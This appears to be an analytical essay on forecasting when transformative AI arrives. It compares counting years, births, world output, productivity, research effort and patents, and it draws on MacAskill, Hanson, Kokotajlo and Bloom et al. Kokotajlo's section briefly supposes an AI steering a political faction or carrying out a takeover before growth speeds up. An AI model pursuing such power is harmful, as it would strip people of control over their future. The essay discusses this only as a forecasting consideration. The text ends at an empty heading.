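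The assumption can also make the present look much less special if the group includes people not yet born. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) considers the claim that we are among the most influential people who will ever live. If humanity settles even a small part of the galaxy, there could be a trillion trillion people to come. The prior probability of being among the million most influential would then be one in a million trillion. With only a hundred trillion people to come, it would still be one in 100 million.

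MacAskill thinks the evidence cannot overcome odds like these. Raising the claim's probability from one in 100 million to one in ten takes evidence that is about 10 million times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. For a clinical trial result that just reaches statistical significance, that ratio is about three. He adds that the claim is suspicious as well as improbable. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is extremely unlikely, but if the cards come out in perfect order, the better explanation is that nobody shuffled them. Similarly, if we seem to be the most influential people ever, the better explanation may be that we have reasoned badly.

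### The replies to MacAskill

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that most of the improbability of living in the most influential century comes from being early in history. If about 10% of all humans so far are alive today, then living in that century is only about ten times as surprising as being among the first 100 billion people in a vast future. Anyone who demands extraordinary evidence that we are influential should demand nearly as much that we are early. Yet we appear to have plenty of evidence that we are early, unless humanity has a short future or we live in a simulation, and accepting this makes being influential much less surprising.

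This reply is a strong objection to the tiny prior, but it does not settle how much influence early people have. MacAskill argues that influence has been rising as knowledge improves. An educated European in 1600 knew nothing about most risks to humanity's survival and could have done little about them, so we should prefer that they had saved their money for us. By the same reasoning, people in later centuries may be more influential than we are.

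The philosopher Andreas Mogensen objects to how MacAskill frames the question. Parfit, who coined the phrase "hinge of history", meant a dangerous period that humanity might not survive. MacAskill's version assumes that humanity survives and spreads to the stars. Mogensen (2022) points out in *The hinge of history hypothesis* that, under this assumption, preventing extinction now would not be urgent.

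Mogensen would assume only that the expected number of future people is astronomical, which makes the prior much higher. Let $N$ be the number of people alive now or yet to be born, in millions. The prior probability of being among the million most influential of them is the average of $1/N$ over all possible futures, not 1 divided by the average of $N$. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last. That possibility alone contributes 0.1/7,700, or about one in 77,000, which is some 13 orders of magnitude more than MacAskill's one in a million trillion. The calculation is correct, but nearly all of this probability comes from futures in which humanity soon dies out and few other people could be more influential than us. It does not show that we are likely to be the most influential people in a long history.

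MacAskill thinks fast growth is the best argument against his own position. The world economy cannot keep growing at close to its present pace for 10,000 years, so the present is unusual no matter how many people live later. Fast technological progress also means that humanity sooner reaches any invention that could settle its future. He says that if there is even a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth, we should give at least a 10% chance to its falling within the 10,000 years around us. He does not think this is a reason to pick our own century over others in the next few thousand years.

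### Influence is not an arrival date

A forecaster could accept MacAskill's prior and still expect transformative AI by 2040, because the prior depends on how many people are still to come, and that number can vary without changing the arrival date. Even if AI arrives in 2040, the prior probability of being among the million most influential of those people could be one in 10,000, if 10 billion are still to come, or one in a million trillion, if a trillion trillion are.

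In his exchange with Ord, MacAskill acknowledged that they were setting priors on different propositions. Ord was asking whether an event such as extinction or a permanent lock-in of values would happen this century, while MacAskill was asking whether he was one of the most influential people ever. Another participant compared this to the difference between predicting the first year in which someone is called Steve and predicting the year with the most Steves. A forecast of transformative AI is of the first kind, since it predicts when something will first happen.

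In Kremer's model, a larger population brings an invention sooner, but population growth also reduces each person's influence, because their resources become a smaller share of the total. The researcher Carl Shulman argued in the same discussion that this makes influential people more likely to live early. He would spread the probability of the lock-in over levels of technology more than over calendar years, with the chance rising as the necessary technology gets closer.

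The questions are connected, however, if the arrival of AI would permanently decide humanity's future, because whoever shaped that event would have enormous influence. MacAskill's low prior then counts against the combined claim that AI will arrive soon, fix the future permanently and leave us able to affect the outcome. The prior doesn't determine which part to reject, so a forecaster can keep the early date and doubt that the effects will be permanent.

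### Slowing population growth

A forecast that counts people depends on future population, and population growth has slowed from about 2% a year in the 1960s. The Population Reference Bureau projects growth of about 0.9% a year between 2022 and 2035 and 0.6% between 2035 and 2050. Yearly births barely change, at 135 to 138 million.

If progress is measured in person-years, the slowdown in population growth delays the date of even odds on transformative AI by more than a century. The odds become even when the cumulative total doubles, which would take about 82 years if population grew by 2% a year and about 210 years if it stayed at its present level. If population instead shrank by 1% a year indefinitely, only another 830 billion person-years would ever accumulate. The total would then never double, and the probability of transformative AI would never exceed 33%.

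The slowdown also weakens the causal argument. When $\phi$ is less than 1 in Jones's equation, steady population growth at rate $n$ leads to technological growth at rate $n/(1-\phi)$. If population stops growing, technology continues to improve, but by a smaller percentage each year. MacAskill cites demographic change as a reason to expect economic growth to slow, or turn negative, by the end of the century.

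The number of researchers can keep growing for a while after population levels off, because a larger share of people can go into research. But if researchers made up 1% of the population and their number doubled every 15 years, everyone would be a researcher within about a century.

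## Counting economic output

Until the last century or two, population was a fair guide to what humanity could do, but incomes have since grown faster than population. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) proposes world output as a more fundamental measure for recent history because it reflects population, technology and capital together.

Forecasters can mean three different things by "weighting by GDP." Depending on the meaning, the estimated chance of transformative AI within 25 years is about 6% or about 50%.

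### Three quantities

Let $Q$ be the world's yearly output, with $Q_0$ its value at the start date and $Q_1$ its value today. Cumulative output is the total produced between the two dates, $\int Q\,dt$. The rise in yearly output is $Q_1 - Q_0$, and the number of doublings is $\log_2(Q_1/Q_0)$. An economy that produces 1, 2 and 4 units in three successive years has a cumulative output of 7, a rise of 3, and two doublings.

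Suppose that output has always grown at a constant rate $g$. The sum of all past output is then $Q_1/g$, a fixed multiple of what the economy produces now. Output in the distant past was close to zero, so the rise is almost equal to $Q_1$. Cumulative output and the rise therefore grow at the same rate, and the share of either that falls within the last $T$ years is

$$1 - e^{-gT}$$

At 3% a year, about 74% of each falls within the last 45 years.

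At 3% annual growth, output doubles every 23 years, so under steady growth counting doublings is the same as counting calendar years. The last 45 years contain 1.9 doublings, and whether that is a large share of all doublings so far depends on how many came before.

In reality, growth has sped up enormously. By the usual estimates, the world economy took more than a thousand years to double after the year 1. Recent decades therefore count for more when progress is measured in doublings than in years, but still for far less than they do in the other two quantities.

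### A life that began in 1981

The World Bank estimates that gross world product (GWP) was about 60 trillion dollars in 1990 and 180 trillion in 2025. These figures are in international dollars at 2021 prices, each of which buys what a US dollar bought in the United States in 2021. The International Monetary Fund's growth rates for the 1980s, listed in DBnomics' *World*, imply that GWP was about 44 trillion in 1981. It therefore grew about fourfold from 1981 to 2025, at slightly more than 3% a year.

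For earlier periods, Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* starts from the World Bank's 1990 figure and works back to the year 1, using growth rates from estimates begun by the economic historian Angus Maddison. The table does much the same with Maddison's world totals, then continues back to 300,000 BCE with growth rates from *Estimating world GDP, one million B.C. — Present* (DeLong, 1998). The last column gives the chance of transformative AI within 25 years of 2025, using the flat prior on the success rate and assuming 3% annual growth.

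| Quantity | Total by 2025 | Part since 1981 | Share since 1981 | Chance within 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative output | 7,400 trillion dollars | 4,300 trillion | 58% | 48% |
| Rise in yearly output | 180 trillion dollars | 136 trillion | 76% | 52% |
| Doublings of yearly output | 17.3 | 2.0 | 12% | 6% |

Assuming steady growth works well for the rise in yearly output, giving 74% instead of 76%, but it overstates the recent share of cumulative output. Foragers, living a few million at a time over nearly 300,000 years, produced about 9% of everything the human economy has ever made, whereas steady growth of 3% a year would imply almost no output before 1800.

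A forecaster who counts doublings will reach a 50% chance of transformative AI much later. The number of doublings would have to rise from 17.3 to 34.6, which would take until about 2430 at 3% annual growth. The economy would then be about 160,000 times its present size, and the assumption of steady growth would become harder to believe than the forecast long before that.

### Alexander's shares

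On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander uses two of these quantities to estimate how much progress happened during deBoer's lifetime. He estimates that 66% of the rise in yearly output happened in that time, since output tripled, and that 20% of the doublings did. He does not calculate cumulative output.

He prefers the logarithmic figure and explains why with a farming example. Suppose the agricultural revolution raised yields from 10 bushels to 100, and a new tractor raises them from 10,000 to 10,100. The tractor adds slightly more corn, but nobody would call it the more important advance. Measured in doublings, the agricultural revolution counts for about 230 times as much.

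But the 20% is too high for the whole of human history. A tripling is about 1.6 doublings, which is a fifth of the total only if there have been about eight doublings. On Maddison's figures, eight doublings take us back to the 16th century. Alexander does not name a start date. Starting in the year 1 gives 17%, which he may have rounded up, while starting in 300,000 BCE gives about 9%.

The start date of the record affects Alexander's estimate of a 30% chance of a singularity within a lifetime. He guesses, partly from productivity data, that the single most exciting advance in history has a 15% chance of falling within a given lifetime. He then doubles this because the agricultural and industrial revolutions were both changes on that scale. But a record that starts in the year 1 contains only the industrial revolution. The chance is 17% if we count one revolution at 17%, or 18% if we count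 both at 9% each. Either is still far too high to dismiss a singularity as absurd, which was Alexander's main point.

### Where the early figures come from

Nobody measured the world economy before modern times, so economic historians estimate its past output by multiplying population by income per head. For most of history, they know little about either.

DeLong takes his population figures from Kremer and tries two ways of estimating income before 1820. The first follows Maddison in assuming that income stayed constant in Asia and Africa from 1500 to 1820 and grew slowly elsewhere. It also assumes that everyone lived near subsistence before 1500. The second fits a relationship between population growth and income to data from 1820 onwards, then uses ancient population growth to infer ancient income (Newberry 2023, *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*).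 This makes some sense in a Malthusian world, where better-fed people have more surviving children, but it means estimating the income of Stone Age foragers from a pattern observed during industrialization.

With either method, estimates of ancient output are mostly population estimates converted into dollars. Maddison's figure for India is exactly 33.75 billion dollars, at 1990 prices, in both the year 1 and the year 1000, because both figures come from multiplying the same assumed population by the same assumed income per person. The match is therefore not evidence that the economy stagnated. For years before about 1800, counting cumulative output is nearly the same as counting person-years and adds little new evidence.

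The population estimates are themselves weak. Newberry compared six population datasets and found the quality of all the long-run estimates "surprisingly poor". Many rely on a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who based their estimate for before 10,000 BCE partly on the density of modern gorilla populations and joked that they had occasionally pulled figures out of the sky. Kremer used their numbers, DeLong used Kremer's, and Maddison filled gaps in his own work from the same atlas, so agreement among these series is not independent confirmation.

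Newberry's preferred source is HYDE, a database of historical population and land use, although its figures for the period before the mid-20th century are nearly identical to the atlas's. Its compilers give an uncertainty of 5% for 1900, 25% for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 95% for 10,000 BCE. They also offer a range twice as wide, which would include negative populations for the earliest dates.

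Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who has criticized attempts to fit growth models to this data, also doubts the data for more recent centuries. He is confident that the economy grew much more between 1500 and 1800 than in the three centuries before, but regards population figures for most of the world in that period as guesses. He recalls that even in the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%. He concludes that nobody should read much into the exact shape of the curve.

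Garfinkel's criticism most weakens forecasts that depend on how growth rates changed over thousands of years, and it matters less for a simple count of output. Yearly output has risen by 180 trillion dollars since the origin of our species, whether the first humans produced one billion dollars a year or five. The number of doublings depends only on output at the start and end of the record, so doubling the estimate for 300,000 BCE removes just one of the 17.3 doublings. Cumulative output depends more on the early estimates because it includes every year in between. If people produced twice as much before the year 1 as the estimates imply, the share of cumulative output produced since 1981 falls from 58% to 52%, and if they produced half as much, it rises to 62%.

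Even Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, which defends a forecast of explosive growth this century, acknowledges that better data might show distinct growth eras rather than the gradual acceleration its author sees. He thinks his conclusions would mostly hold, but the arguments for them would be somewhat weaker.

A larger problem with counting doublings is deciding what counts as output. DeLong prefers a version of his series that multiplies modern income by four to reflect the much greater variety of things people can now buy. He says he would be extremely unhappy with his present income if he could only buy things that existed before 1800. Newberry replies that the fair comparison is with someone who grew up around 1800 and never knew what they were missing, and points out that the factor of four is arbitrary. Multiplying by four adds two doublings, as many as the world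 economy achieved between 1981 and 2025.

Hanson uses DeLong's preferred series but replaces its oldest population figures, which came from a single 1960 source, with estimates based on genetic evidence. His record starts two million years ago with about 10,000 people. The doublings in his growth eras add up to nearly 26 by 2000, or about 27 by 2025. This lowers the share of doublings since 1981 to 8% and the chance of transformative AI within 25 years to about 4%. The doublings measure therefore puts the chance between 4% and 6%. This range is narrow given the state of the evidence, and much narrower than the gap between the results from doublings and those from the other two quantities.

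### What a dollar of output stands for

The assumption that every unit of progress is equally likely to produce transformative AI implies a different claim about how inventions happen, depending on which of the three quantities is used to measure progress.

Hanson suggests that the number of chances to discover a faster way of growing may be proportional to the size of the economy. This supports counting cumulative output. A larger economy can pay for more laboratories, machines and experiments. If a constant share of output goes to attempts at discovery, every dollar ever produced has bought the same number of attempts. But the share probably hasn't been constant, because a farming society that spends nearly all its output on food has little left for research. A dollar of ancient output therefore probably bought fewer attempts than a dollar does now. Correcting for this would raise recent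 decades' share of the total above 58%.

He also considers that some ways of growing may be impossible until the economy reaches a minimum size, density or level of technology. In that case, the forecaster should look at yearly output, because what the economy produced a thousand years ago cannot help pay for a project that needs a trillion dollars this year. If each extra trillion dollars of yearly output is equally likely to make the project affordable, the forecaster should measure progress by the dollar increase in yearly output. But a forecaster who has no idea whether the threshold is twice today's output or a thousand times it should give equal weight to each doubling.

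The case for counting doublings seems stronger when output is meant to reflect technology. Yearly output rises by more dollars today partly because the same improvement applies to a much larger economy. The same 1% gain in efficiency that adds 1.8 trillion dollars today would have added about 2 billion in the year 1. If output is meant to reflect resources, the case for counting dollars is stronger, because the amount a research budget can buy is proportional to its size. The two arguments are compatible, since AI depends on both ideas and resources.

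Economic output is useful because it summarizes many technologies at once. Someone who counted patents or engine power would have to decide how an improvement in engines compares with one in medicine. Market prices provide a common scale, but it has well-known gaps. When a product becomes extremely cheap, its share of spending can shrink even as people use far more of it, and GDP largely misses the value of things people get for free.

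The rise in yearly output also has a technical defect as a measure of progress because it can be negative. GWP fell from 152 trillion dollars in 2019 to 148 trillion in 2020, so the formula gives a probability of about minus 3% that transformative AI would arrive in 2020. Counting only new highs in output avoids negative probabilities, but it makes the probability zero during every recession, even though researchers keep working. Counting doublings of output has the same defect. Cumulative output avoids it because even a shrinking economy adds to the total.

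### Kokotajlo's objection

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo rejects GDP as a guide to the timing of AI in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020). He argues that faster economic growth would be an effect of advanced AI, and that it might come years after the events that matter most. He compares predicting AI from GDP trends to predicting fossil fuel use from global temperature trends.

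Kokotajlo is concerned with a "point of no return", after which people have lost most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. He sees no reason to expect this to coincide with an acceleration in economic growth, since the two could require different AI capabilities and follow them after different delays. An AI that cost a million dollars a day to run might be able to direct a political faction, but it would be too expensive to replace ordinary workers. Accelerating the world economy would also take new factories, products and supply chains, so a military or political takeover could be quicker. A government might also keep its best systems secret and off the market.

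His historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, Europeans ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, while GWP, on his reading of the data, was still on the trend it had followed since antiquity. Growth really picked up only around 1850, when it was far too late for the conquered societies to change the outcome.

A commenter on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* replied that growth was already accelerating by 1700. DeLong's series supports the commenter: output grew by about 0.27% a year between 1400 and 1700, compared with 0.06% between the year 1 and 1400. But these rates come from the same guesses about population that Garfinkel distrusts, and even the faster one would have been too slow for anyone at the time to notice. The conquests may also have caused some of the growth, since potatoes and maize from the Americas helped feed larger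 populations elsewhere. The example still shows that a permanent shift in power can come long before rapid growth, although Kokotajlo himself warns against relying heavily on the analogy.

The commenter also favoured data on individual countries, which are more reliable than world totals. Kokotajlo agreed that the GDP of the most advanced countries would be a better measure than GWP, since growth will probably accelerate there first, but he thought most of his argument still applied.

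He raises another objection himself, that AI could be economically useful in many more ways than it could cause a disaster, so growth should accelerate at least somewhat beforehand. He answers that AI would have to automate an unusually large share of human work, perhaps 30%, to accelerate growth, and that by then it could plausibly also do whatever was needed to bring about a point of no return. This shows that the order of events is uncertain, which is all he claims.

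Most of this argument is about which event to forecast. Transformative AI is defined by its effect on the economy, so a forecast of a 50% chance within 23 years is a forecast of that effect, and the decisive developments in AI could come years earlier. Someone estimating the time left to prevent a disaster should subtract the delay between those developments and their economic effect.

The comparison with temperature is less convincing as an objection to using GDP as a clock. A warmer planet is a result of burning fuel and not the main reason people burn it, whereas economic output pays for AI research. Past output can therefore help to show how many chances there have been to invent AI, even if AI has not yet affected growth. Kokotajlo's argument does count against treating slow growth as evidence that transformative AI is far away, because investors can invest heavily in AI while GWP continues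 to grow by 3% a year.

Kokotajlo argues that measuring the right thing matters more than measuring precisely, so being concrete and easy to measure is not enough to justify using GWP. He thinks the market value of the leading AI projects would be a significantly better proxy. It would respond much sooner to progress in AI, but no such projects existed for nearly all of the 300,000 years GWP is meant to cover.

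## Counting technological progress

An economy's output can rise because it has more workers and machines, which do not by themselves bring a new invention closer. Technology therefore looks like a better measure of progress towards AI, an invention that depends on earlier ones. But technology has no natural unit, unlike time, births or money, so forecasters have to use proxies. These measure either the results of research or the effort put into it, and they give very different forecasts.

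### Total factor productivity

The usual proxy for results is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. Economists cannot observe it directly, so they calculate its growth as a residual, weighting the growth of each input by its share of income. Suppose output grows by 3% in a year, while the capital stock grows by 3% and hours worked by 1%. If a third of income goes to the owners of capital and two thirds to workers, capital accounts for 1 percentage point of the growth and labour for 0.67 points. The remaining 1.33 points are TFP growth.

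Measured TFP growth depends on which inputs are counted. If better education made each hour of work 0.5% more effective, an economist who counts education as part of labour would report TFP growth of only 1 point. Marginal Revolution's *New results on total factor productivity and the import of creative destruction* (2017) raises the related concern that some innovation may count as investment instead of TFP, because innovation often comes built into new machines.

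Guzey, Rischel and colleagues argue in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that nobody should use TFP to measure innovation. US TFP fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose by 16%, and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. The economy was in crisis, and in a recession output falls faster than firms shed workers and machines, so TFP drops even though no technology has been lost.

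Recessions matter less over a century than over a decade, but some declines in TFP last much longer than a recession. Italy's TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970, even though its income per person had doubled. Italy can use technology from all over the world, so its TFP probably depends more on how well its economy works than on what humanity knows how to do. That is a reason to use figures from countries at the technological frontier, although Guzey and colleagues point out that France and Britain also had lower TFP in 2019 than in 2003.

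TFP also has the same gaps as GDP. When Wikipedia displaced the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, readers gained a reference work with over 60 times as many articles, but the revenue from encyclopedia sales dropped out of GDP.

### Checking Alexander's shares

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander looks at TFP because people who believe that progress has slowed usually cite it. He estimates "from eyeballing this paper" that about 35% of all growth in TFP, and 15% of all growth in its logarithm, happened during deBoer's lifetime. He does not name the paper or say when its record starts. The two figures are compatible, since both would be correct if TFP had risen about 14-fold in total and 1.5-fold since deBoer's birth in 1981.

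*Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) analyses US TFP from 1890 to 2022, which allows a rough check of Alexander's figures. (The Jones here is Callum Jones of the Federal Reserve, not the Charles Jones whose equation generalizes Kremer's.) With TFP in 1890 set at 1, it rose by about 0.02 a year until the 1930s and by about 0.07 a year from 1950. The paper's estimates imply a level of about 8 in 2022. About 41% of the rise since 1890, and 21% of the rise in the logarithm, came after 1981. Alexander's figures are in the right range, though somewhat low for a record of that length.

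Neither calculation covers all of human history, for which nobody has TFP data. Malthus's assumption that population grows until incomes return to subsistence gives a crude substitute. If land receives a third of all income, doubling the population on the same land lowers income per person by about a fifth, and technology has to improve by 26% to offset this. World population grew about 750-fold between 50,000 BCE and 1890, from 2 million to 1.5 billion, so technology must have improved about ninefold. Adding this improvement to the American record lowers the share of progress since 1981 to 36% of the rise in TFP and 10% of the rise in its logarithm.

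A much earlier start date would therefore barely change Alexander's 35%, because so little of the absolute rise happened before 1890. It would lower his 15% by about a third, and his 30% chance of a singularity would fall by the same proportion because he got it by doubling the 15%.

### Has progress slowed?

DeBoer accepts Alexander's shares for the sake of argument, but replies that technological growth has already slowed since about 1970 and may well slow further. He relies mainly on *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* by the economist Robert Gordon. He also compares the fifteen years between the first iPhone and the iPhone 14 with the fifteen years between Sputnik and Apollo 17. Most Americans in 1910 had neither indoor plumbing nor electricity, and by 1960 nearly all had both.

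Plumbing cannot produce those gains again, as deBoer recognizes, because a home needs connecting only once. Such examples show that one set of improvements is complete. To show that progress as a whole has slowed, he needs an aggregate measure, and TFP supports him if its growth is measured in percentages. According to Jones and colleagues, trend US TFP growth fell from about 2.5% a year just after the Second World War to about 1% sixty years later.

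The same record shows no slowdown when growth is measured in absolute terms. Since the war, TFP has risen each year by about 2.5% of its 1947 level. Once TFP has doubled, the same addition is half as large in percentage terms. Jones and colleagues tested this additive model against the standard exponential one by using each to predict TFP ten years ahead. Across 23 countries, the exponential model's errors were typically 30% to 60% larger.

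However, the additive model cannot describe all of history. If TFP had always risen by 0.02 a year, as it did in the decades after 1890, it would have been zero in 1840. Jones and colleagues accept that the yearly addition grows during industrial revolutions, and find one such jump in the 1930s. A critique cited in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Philippon's work found that exponential growth fits longer records better. According to the critique, the additive model does well on recent data mainly because of how it treats random errors. There is strong evidence that percentage growth has fallen since the war, but only weak evidence about what will happen over the next century.

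Inflation makes the slowdown harder to measure because statisticians have to separate price increases from improvements in quality. If a phone costs 5% more than last year's model but is also 5% better, its true price has not risen. A statistician who misses the improvement records 5% inflation and no growth. If statisticians missed one percentage point of quality improvement a year across the economy, the missing progress would be as large as recent measured TFP growth.

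This error can explain a slowdown only if it has become worse. Price indices also poorly captured the gains from the refrigerator, the television and antibiotics, so TFP may understate progress in the middle of the 20th century too. Free digital services are a reason to think that the error has grown, but it would have to have grown by more than a percentage point a year to account for the whole decline. Economists are also still revising the early figures. Gerben Bakker, Nicholas Crafts and Pieter Woltjer, quoted on Marginal Revolution, found that US TFP grew more slowly between 1899 and 1941 than economists had thought. If they are right, growth has fallen less from its pre-war rate than it seemed.

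A past slowdown affects the forecast less than deBoer suggests, because Alexander's shares come from the actual record, which already includes it. The 41 years after 1981 make up 31% of the time since 1890. If TFP had grown by a constant percentage, they would also contain 31% of the growth in its logarithm. They contain only 21%, partly because of the slowdown. A further slowdown would lower the chance of transformative AI in the coming decades roughly in proportion. DeBoer's point is much more damaging to forecasts that extrapolate an exponential curve.

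### Are ideas getting harder to find?

TFP growth has fallen even though the number of people trying to raise it has soared. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, combine the two trends in a measure that they call research productivity:

$$\text{research productivity} = \frac{\dot A/A}{S}$$

Here $\dot A/A$ is the percentage growth rate of technology and $S$ is the effective number of researchers, calculated as research spending divided by the average wage of highly skilled workers. If 100 researchers once produced 2% annual growth and the same growth now takes 200, research productivity has halved.

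Their best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. This amounts to steady growth of 35% a year from 1971 to 2014. Because the research effort behind that steady growth rose 18-fold, research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year. The decline depends on which spending counts as chip research, and with other industry-wide counts in the 2017 working paper behind the article, the factor ranges from 8 to 26.

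For the US economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while TFP growth has fallen by a little less than half. Research productivity has therefore fallen by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years. The United States has to double its research effort that often to keep TFP growing at the same percentage rate, but effort has grown by 4.3% a year, which doubles it only every 16 years.

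Research productivity falls quickly in chips mainly because chips improve so quickly. The estimates in the working paper imply that a further percentage gain becomes only about 15% harder with each doubling of transistor density, but about ten times harder with each doubling of economy-wide TFP. This is evidence, at least for a modern economy, against Kremer's original model, in which percentage gains never get harder.

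Guzey and colleagues object that the chip result depends on what counts as an idea. Bloom and colleagues assume that each idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage. If each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, the flow of ideas grew more than a million-fold between 1971 and 2014, and research productivity rose by a factor of about 64,000. Bloom and colleagues concede that their definition of an idea is "just a convenient definition" and that a more accurate title for their paper would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

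That narrower question is still the right one for a forecaster who counts percentage gains. Guzey and colleagues also try to overturn the answer to it. They make four adjustments, including one that assumes chip research has lost much of its best talent to software, and find that the effort needed per doubling falls by half instead of rising 18-fold. But they consider it extremely unlikely that the effort really stayed constant, so their exercise casts doubt on the factor of 18 but not on the decline in research productivity. The talent adjustment may also count the same thing twice, because less able researchers should earn less and therefore add less to measured spending.

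*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) also challenges the economy-wide result, using data on patenting by all US firms over 45 years. It finds that the number of patents per unit of research input has risen, and that a firm whose patenting grows still gains about as much in labour productivity as before. However, the growth that firms achieve after allowing for their patents has declined. If this is right, a forecaster who relies on TFP mistakes some other economic problem for a shortage of new technology. The conclusion depends on a patent representing about as much of an idea now as it did in the 1980s.

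### Results or effort

Bloom and colleagues' finding means that a count of results and a count of research effort diverge further every year. When TFP grows at a steady percentage rate, its logarithm rises by the same amount each year, so each year's addition is a smaller share of the total. Cumulative research effort, however, grows by about 4.3% every year.

The table shows how this changes the chance of transformative AI within 25 years of 2026, using the flat prior on the success rate. The calculation assumes that US TFP keeps rising by the same amount each year, and that research effort has always grown by 4.3% a year and will continue to.

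| Measure | Start of the count | Chance within 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of TFP | 50,000 BCE | 4% |
| Logarithm of TFP | 1890 | 8% |
| Level of TFP | 50,000 BCE | 18% |
| Level of TFP | 1890 | 19% |
| Cumulative research effort | no fixed start | 66% |

Counting research effort gives even odds of transformative AI in 16 years, while counting the level of TFP from 1890 gives even odds in about a century. Both estimates use the same history but make different assumptions about which researchers had a chance of inventing transformative AI. Counting effort gives every year of a researcher's work the same weight. Counting the logarithm of TFP gives a year of a researcher's work in the 1930s 41 times the weight of one in the 2000s, because it produced a percentage gain in TFP 41 times as large.

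That weighting is hard to defend for AI. Researchers in the 1930s had no electronic computers, however productive they were in chemistry or engineering. But most of the growth in research effort since then has gone into medicine, vehicles and other fields that do little to bring AI closer, so 66% is not a reliable figure either. A forecaster who prefers to count effort has good reason to count only the effort that goes into AI.

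The two counts would diverge much faster if AI began to do research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) models a surge of AI researchers with an equation like Bloom and colleagues' and finds that TFP could rise about 50-fold in a decade, even as ideas become steadily harder to find. It describes this rise as more than 300 years of progress at the ordinary rate, which is a logarithmic measure expressed in years.

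### Patents and lists of inventions

Counting inventions seems more direct than inferring technology from economic data, and patents provide a ready-made list. But patents exist only for recent centuries, and both patent law and firms' willingness to patent have changed. Patent counts also grow at a different pace from other measures of the same field. In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) found that AI patents and papers double about every ten years over the long run, while their index of results on AI benchmarks doubles every two and a half to three. With the flat prior, doubling every ten years gives an 82% chance of transformative AI within 25 years, and doubling every three gives more than 99%. The index rises both when scores improve and when researchers introduce new tests, so its doubling has no obvious connection to how much progress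 is still needed.

A simple count also treats a minor patent as equal to a major one. The CD index is one attempt to correct this. It gives a patent a high score if later inventors cite it without citing the earlier work it built on. *Below the Surface* (2026) reports that the average score fell by about 80% for patents between 1980 and 2010, and by about 90% for scientific papers between 1945 and 2010. If the yearly number of patents rose eightfold from 1980 to 2010 and each counted in proportion to its score, the weighted total would rise by only 60%. But the score measures how far an invention displaces its predecessors, and an advance can be valuable without displacing anything. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) identifies at least five measures of research productivity in the literature and notes that they do not rise and fall together.

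Lists of great inventions go back much further, but whoever compiles them decides how finely to divide each advance. One list might count the computer as a single entry, while another counts the transistor, the integrated circuit and the microprocessor. Dividing only the recent entries makes progress appear to accelerate, whereas dividing every entry into three would not affect the forecast, which depends only on ratios. Compilers are likely to divide recent entries more finely because they know recent technology in more detail. Stone Age people must have improved rope, clothing and traps many times, but most of those improvements left no trace. DeBoer complains about charts of progress that make the step from the Apple Macintosh to the hybrid car look larger than the one from the telescope to the telephone.

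There is also an opposite bias, against recent inventions, because it can take decades to recognize which ones were important. Even a perfect list of great inventions would leave out much of technological progress. Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer rejected the claim that four great inventions caused most US TFP growth in the early 20th century, finding that the growth was spread broadly across the economy.

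## Counting doublings between growth eras

The definition of transformative AI compares it with the agricultural and industrial revolutions. If those were earlier cases of the same kind of event, the historical record contains two successes, and a forecaster can ask how much the economy tends to grow between one such change and the next. A forecaster who instead counts the years, births or dollars that have passed without transformative AI has no successes to work from. The usual figures come from Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which he first wrote in 1998 and revised several times in 2000.

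### Hanson's eras

Hanson measures world output by the number of people it could support at a subsistence income. His series has 54 data points over two million years, but only two fall before 10,000 BC: the starting population of about 10,000 and an estimate of about half a million for 750,000 BC.

He describes this history as a sequence of growth modes, each with its own constant growth rate. A new mode begins as a small, fast-growing sector inside the old economy. It barely affects total growth until it is large enough to dominate the economy, which then grows at close to the new sector's rate.

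Hanson fits the series in two ways. The first simply adds up four exponential curves. The second combines three of them using a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution (CES). If the old sector produces $x$ and the new one $y$, total output is

$$C(x,y) = (x^a + y^a)^{1/a}$$

With $a = 1$ this is ordinary addition. A larger $a$ makes the switch to the new sector more sudden, while an $a$ close to 0 stretches it out. The best fit has $a = 2.4$ for the transition to farming and 0.094 for the transition to industry. According to Hanson, this is because farming competed with hunting for land and labour, whereas farming and industry helped each other.

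| | Four curves added | Three curves, CES |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time, foraging | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Doubling time, farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Doubling time, industry | 15 years, after a stage of 58 years | 6.3 years |
| Growth during foraging | 8.7 doublings | 8.9 doublings |
| Growth during farming | 7.5 doublings | 7.6 doublings |
| Industry becomes the larger part | 1903 | 2020 |

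In both fits, the two finished eras differed greatly in length but produced similar amounts of growth. Output grew more than 400-fold during the foraging era and nearly 200-fold during the farming era. In the CES fit, the doubling time also fell by similar factors, about 250 at the first transition and about 140 at the second.

Neither fit describes the last three centuries very naturally. Hanson finds the 58-year stage hard to interpret and suspects it appears only because a sum of exponentials cannot otherwise produce a slow transition. The CES fit removes that stage but implies that the "old" economy was still the larger part until 2020, so the "old" economy must include much more than farming.

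### The next era

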